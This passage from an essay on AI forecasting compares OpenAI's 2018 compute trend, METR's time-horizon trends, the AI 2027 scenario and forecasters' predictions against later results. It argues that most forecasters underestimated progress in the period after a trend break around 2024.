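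The evidence above is all about costs. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production would depart from an exponential trend more often than costs do. Training compute has to be bought, so it resembles production in this respect.

### Eight years after "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart showed a 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That rise puts AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, at about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. If the trend had continued, the largest runs would have reached about 4 × 10³¹ operations by September 2025, after another 28 doublings.

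The largest published estimate at that date was Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, so the trend's prediction was about 80,000 times too high. Even if there had been an undisclosed training run ten times the size of Grok 4's, the prediction would still have been about 8,000 times too high.

The extrapolated trend in compute failed almost immediately. In 2020, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied roughly 500 times as much.

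The growth before 2018 came largely from researchers catching up to available hardware. AlexNet was trained on two consumer graphics cards in 2012, when few researchers used such chips. By 2014 to 2016, the largest projects used 10 to 100 chips. New methods then made it practical to use far more together, and researchers became willing to pay for them. A field can go from two chips to thousands within a few years, but repeating that increase would require millions of chips.

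OpenAI's own figures implied that the trend would run into a spending limit within about six years. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and considered absolute limits far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But spending that starts at $5 million and doubles every 3.4 months reaches $1 trillion in five years. Chips that became twice as cost-effective every two years would add less than a year. Within two months of the post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this pace would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to limit the trend eventually, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term.

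Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million. At the same price per operation, a training run on OpenAI's trend would have cost about $39 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

A slower trend predicted later training compute much better. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for most systems was doubling every 5.7 months. The largest runs at the time used about 10²⁴ operations, so that rate implies roughly 1.5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, within a factor of about three of Grok 4's training compute. This growth was also expensive, but companies could still raise the money.

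### Two curves for time horizons

Extrapolating from METR's original seven-month doubling time gave a forecast that was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied 3.6 hours by March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated that month, reached at least 16 hours. Even the low end of METR's interval, 8.5 hours, was more than twice the forecast.

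METR's more speculative estimate for 2024, a doubling time of three to five months, implies 6 to 20 hours for March 2026, a better forecast than the established trend gave. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records make better forecasts, but this depends on a stable rate. After a trend break, older data pull the forecast towards a rate that no longer applies. In early 2025, nobody could be sure that there had been a break.

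It was also easy to conclude too soon that the faster trend had ended. In October 2025, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, below GPT-5's. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), an online discussion of METR's results, had expected growth to turn into an S-curve and concluded that the faster exponential had not held up, but admitted that this was only one data point. Four months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

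AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made a much steeper forecast. One of its charts showed a superexponential curve for the 80% time horizon, which another commenter in the same discussion read as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the four-hour figure.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had already conceded in August that progress was slower than in the scenario. He said the curve was a simplified version of the group's model and accepted that people could reasonably judge the group by the curve. But he thought GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict the original model's central path.

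The miss looks smaller when measured in time, because on a curve this steep a forecast that is half a year early is many times too high. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. If it was doubling about every four months, it passed four hours around June, six months later than forecast.

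The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, and found that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario described. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. Some things, such as revenue, moved faster than in the scenario. AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If the overall pace stayed at 70 to 90 per cent, an event set in March 2027 in the scenario would happen between May 2027 and January 2028.

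A broadly accurate scenario doesn't show that the curve behind it was right. The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the scenario's model in mid-2025. Many curves are superexponential, and titotal drew two that fit METR's data closely, each with three adjustable numbers. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. The model's simulations also all started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, as if METR's measurements had no error.

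Those criticisms were sound, but titotal's alternative also had problems. It used the long-run doubling time of seven months, because the recent speed-up might be noise or a temporary bump. Nearly a year after METR published its trend, titotal wrote that METR's exponential had held up and AI 2027's superexponential growth had not. But by March 2026, the seven-month trend's predictions were far too low.

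Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that superexponential growth in 50% time horizons is well under way. METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months does not yet confirm this.

### Which way forecasters erred

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best model measured at that point had a time horizon of about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast a little in case the recent speed-up was real.

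By February, Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth Cotra had expected for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she was wary of the exact figure but noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess was over 100 hours by December. In September, GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours already reached the top of her original range. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would be about 85 hours at the end of December, so her new guess may turn out slightly too high.

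In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found the same bias almost everywhere. Several of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined as a forecaster. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
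| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's but still much too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

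The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, although formal validation could take years. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

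Company leaders erred the other way, though in Todd's judgement they were only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months took between six and 18. But if time horizons double every four months, a forecast that comes true a year late was eight times too high on its target date. That is a large error for anyone who needs to know the level on a given date rather than when a given level will be reached.

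Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how percentage scores rise. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent has roughly doubled its odds of success, and an equivalent gain would take a model from 10 per cent to about 20, not 12.

The first reason probably explains much of the wider pattern too. If so, the rows in the table are less independent than they look, because one wrong assumption about the pace of progress since 2024 would make several forecasts too low. The record covers only one period, which began soon after a trend break, so it does not show that forecasters always underestimate AI. Doubling every forecast to correct for this could overshoot badly if progress returned to its old rate.

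Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says people who predicted rapid gains in capability were right, but he finds little sign of the transformation that many of them also expected.

### Why some trends held

OpenAI's compute trend and METR's trend both went wrong by a factor of about four a year. OpenAI's was off by a factor of 80,000 after eight years, and METR's fell behind by a factor of 4.4 in 13 months. OpenAI's total error is much larger because it built up over a longer period.

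AI trends also involve unusually large changes in a short time. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while the compute in OpenAI's trend grew more than elevenfold a year. Extending that trend to 2025 meant adding 28 doublings to a record of only 18, even though eight years is a modest horizon for a cost forecast.

An extrapolation's accuracy depends on whether the conditions that produced the trend continue, as well as on how far the trend is extended. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was almost exactly right, because the larger run repeated the method of the smaller ones. The 5.7-month compute trend held without a large error for about seven doublings while companies kept funding it. By contrast, the 3.4-month trend relied on a one-time catch-up, and METR's seven-month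 trend came mostly from models that did not reason before answering.

Curves with a built-in bend have predicted both too much growth and too little. AI 2027's curve bent upward too soon, while the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data predicted a plateau that the next models exceeded. The data available at the time were not enough to locate either bend, so both forecasts depended on an assumption about where it would come. A straight line on a logarithmic axis avoids that assumption, but it is still wrong when the slope changes.

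METR's present trend could be wrong in the same ways. If the time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 400 hours a year later. Another fourfold error could mean a figure as low as 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) or as high as 1,600 hours (most of a working year).
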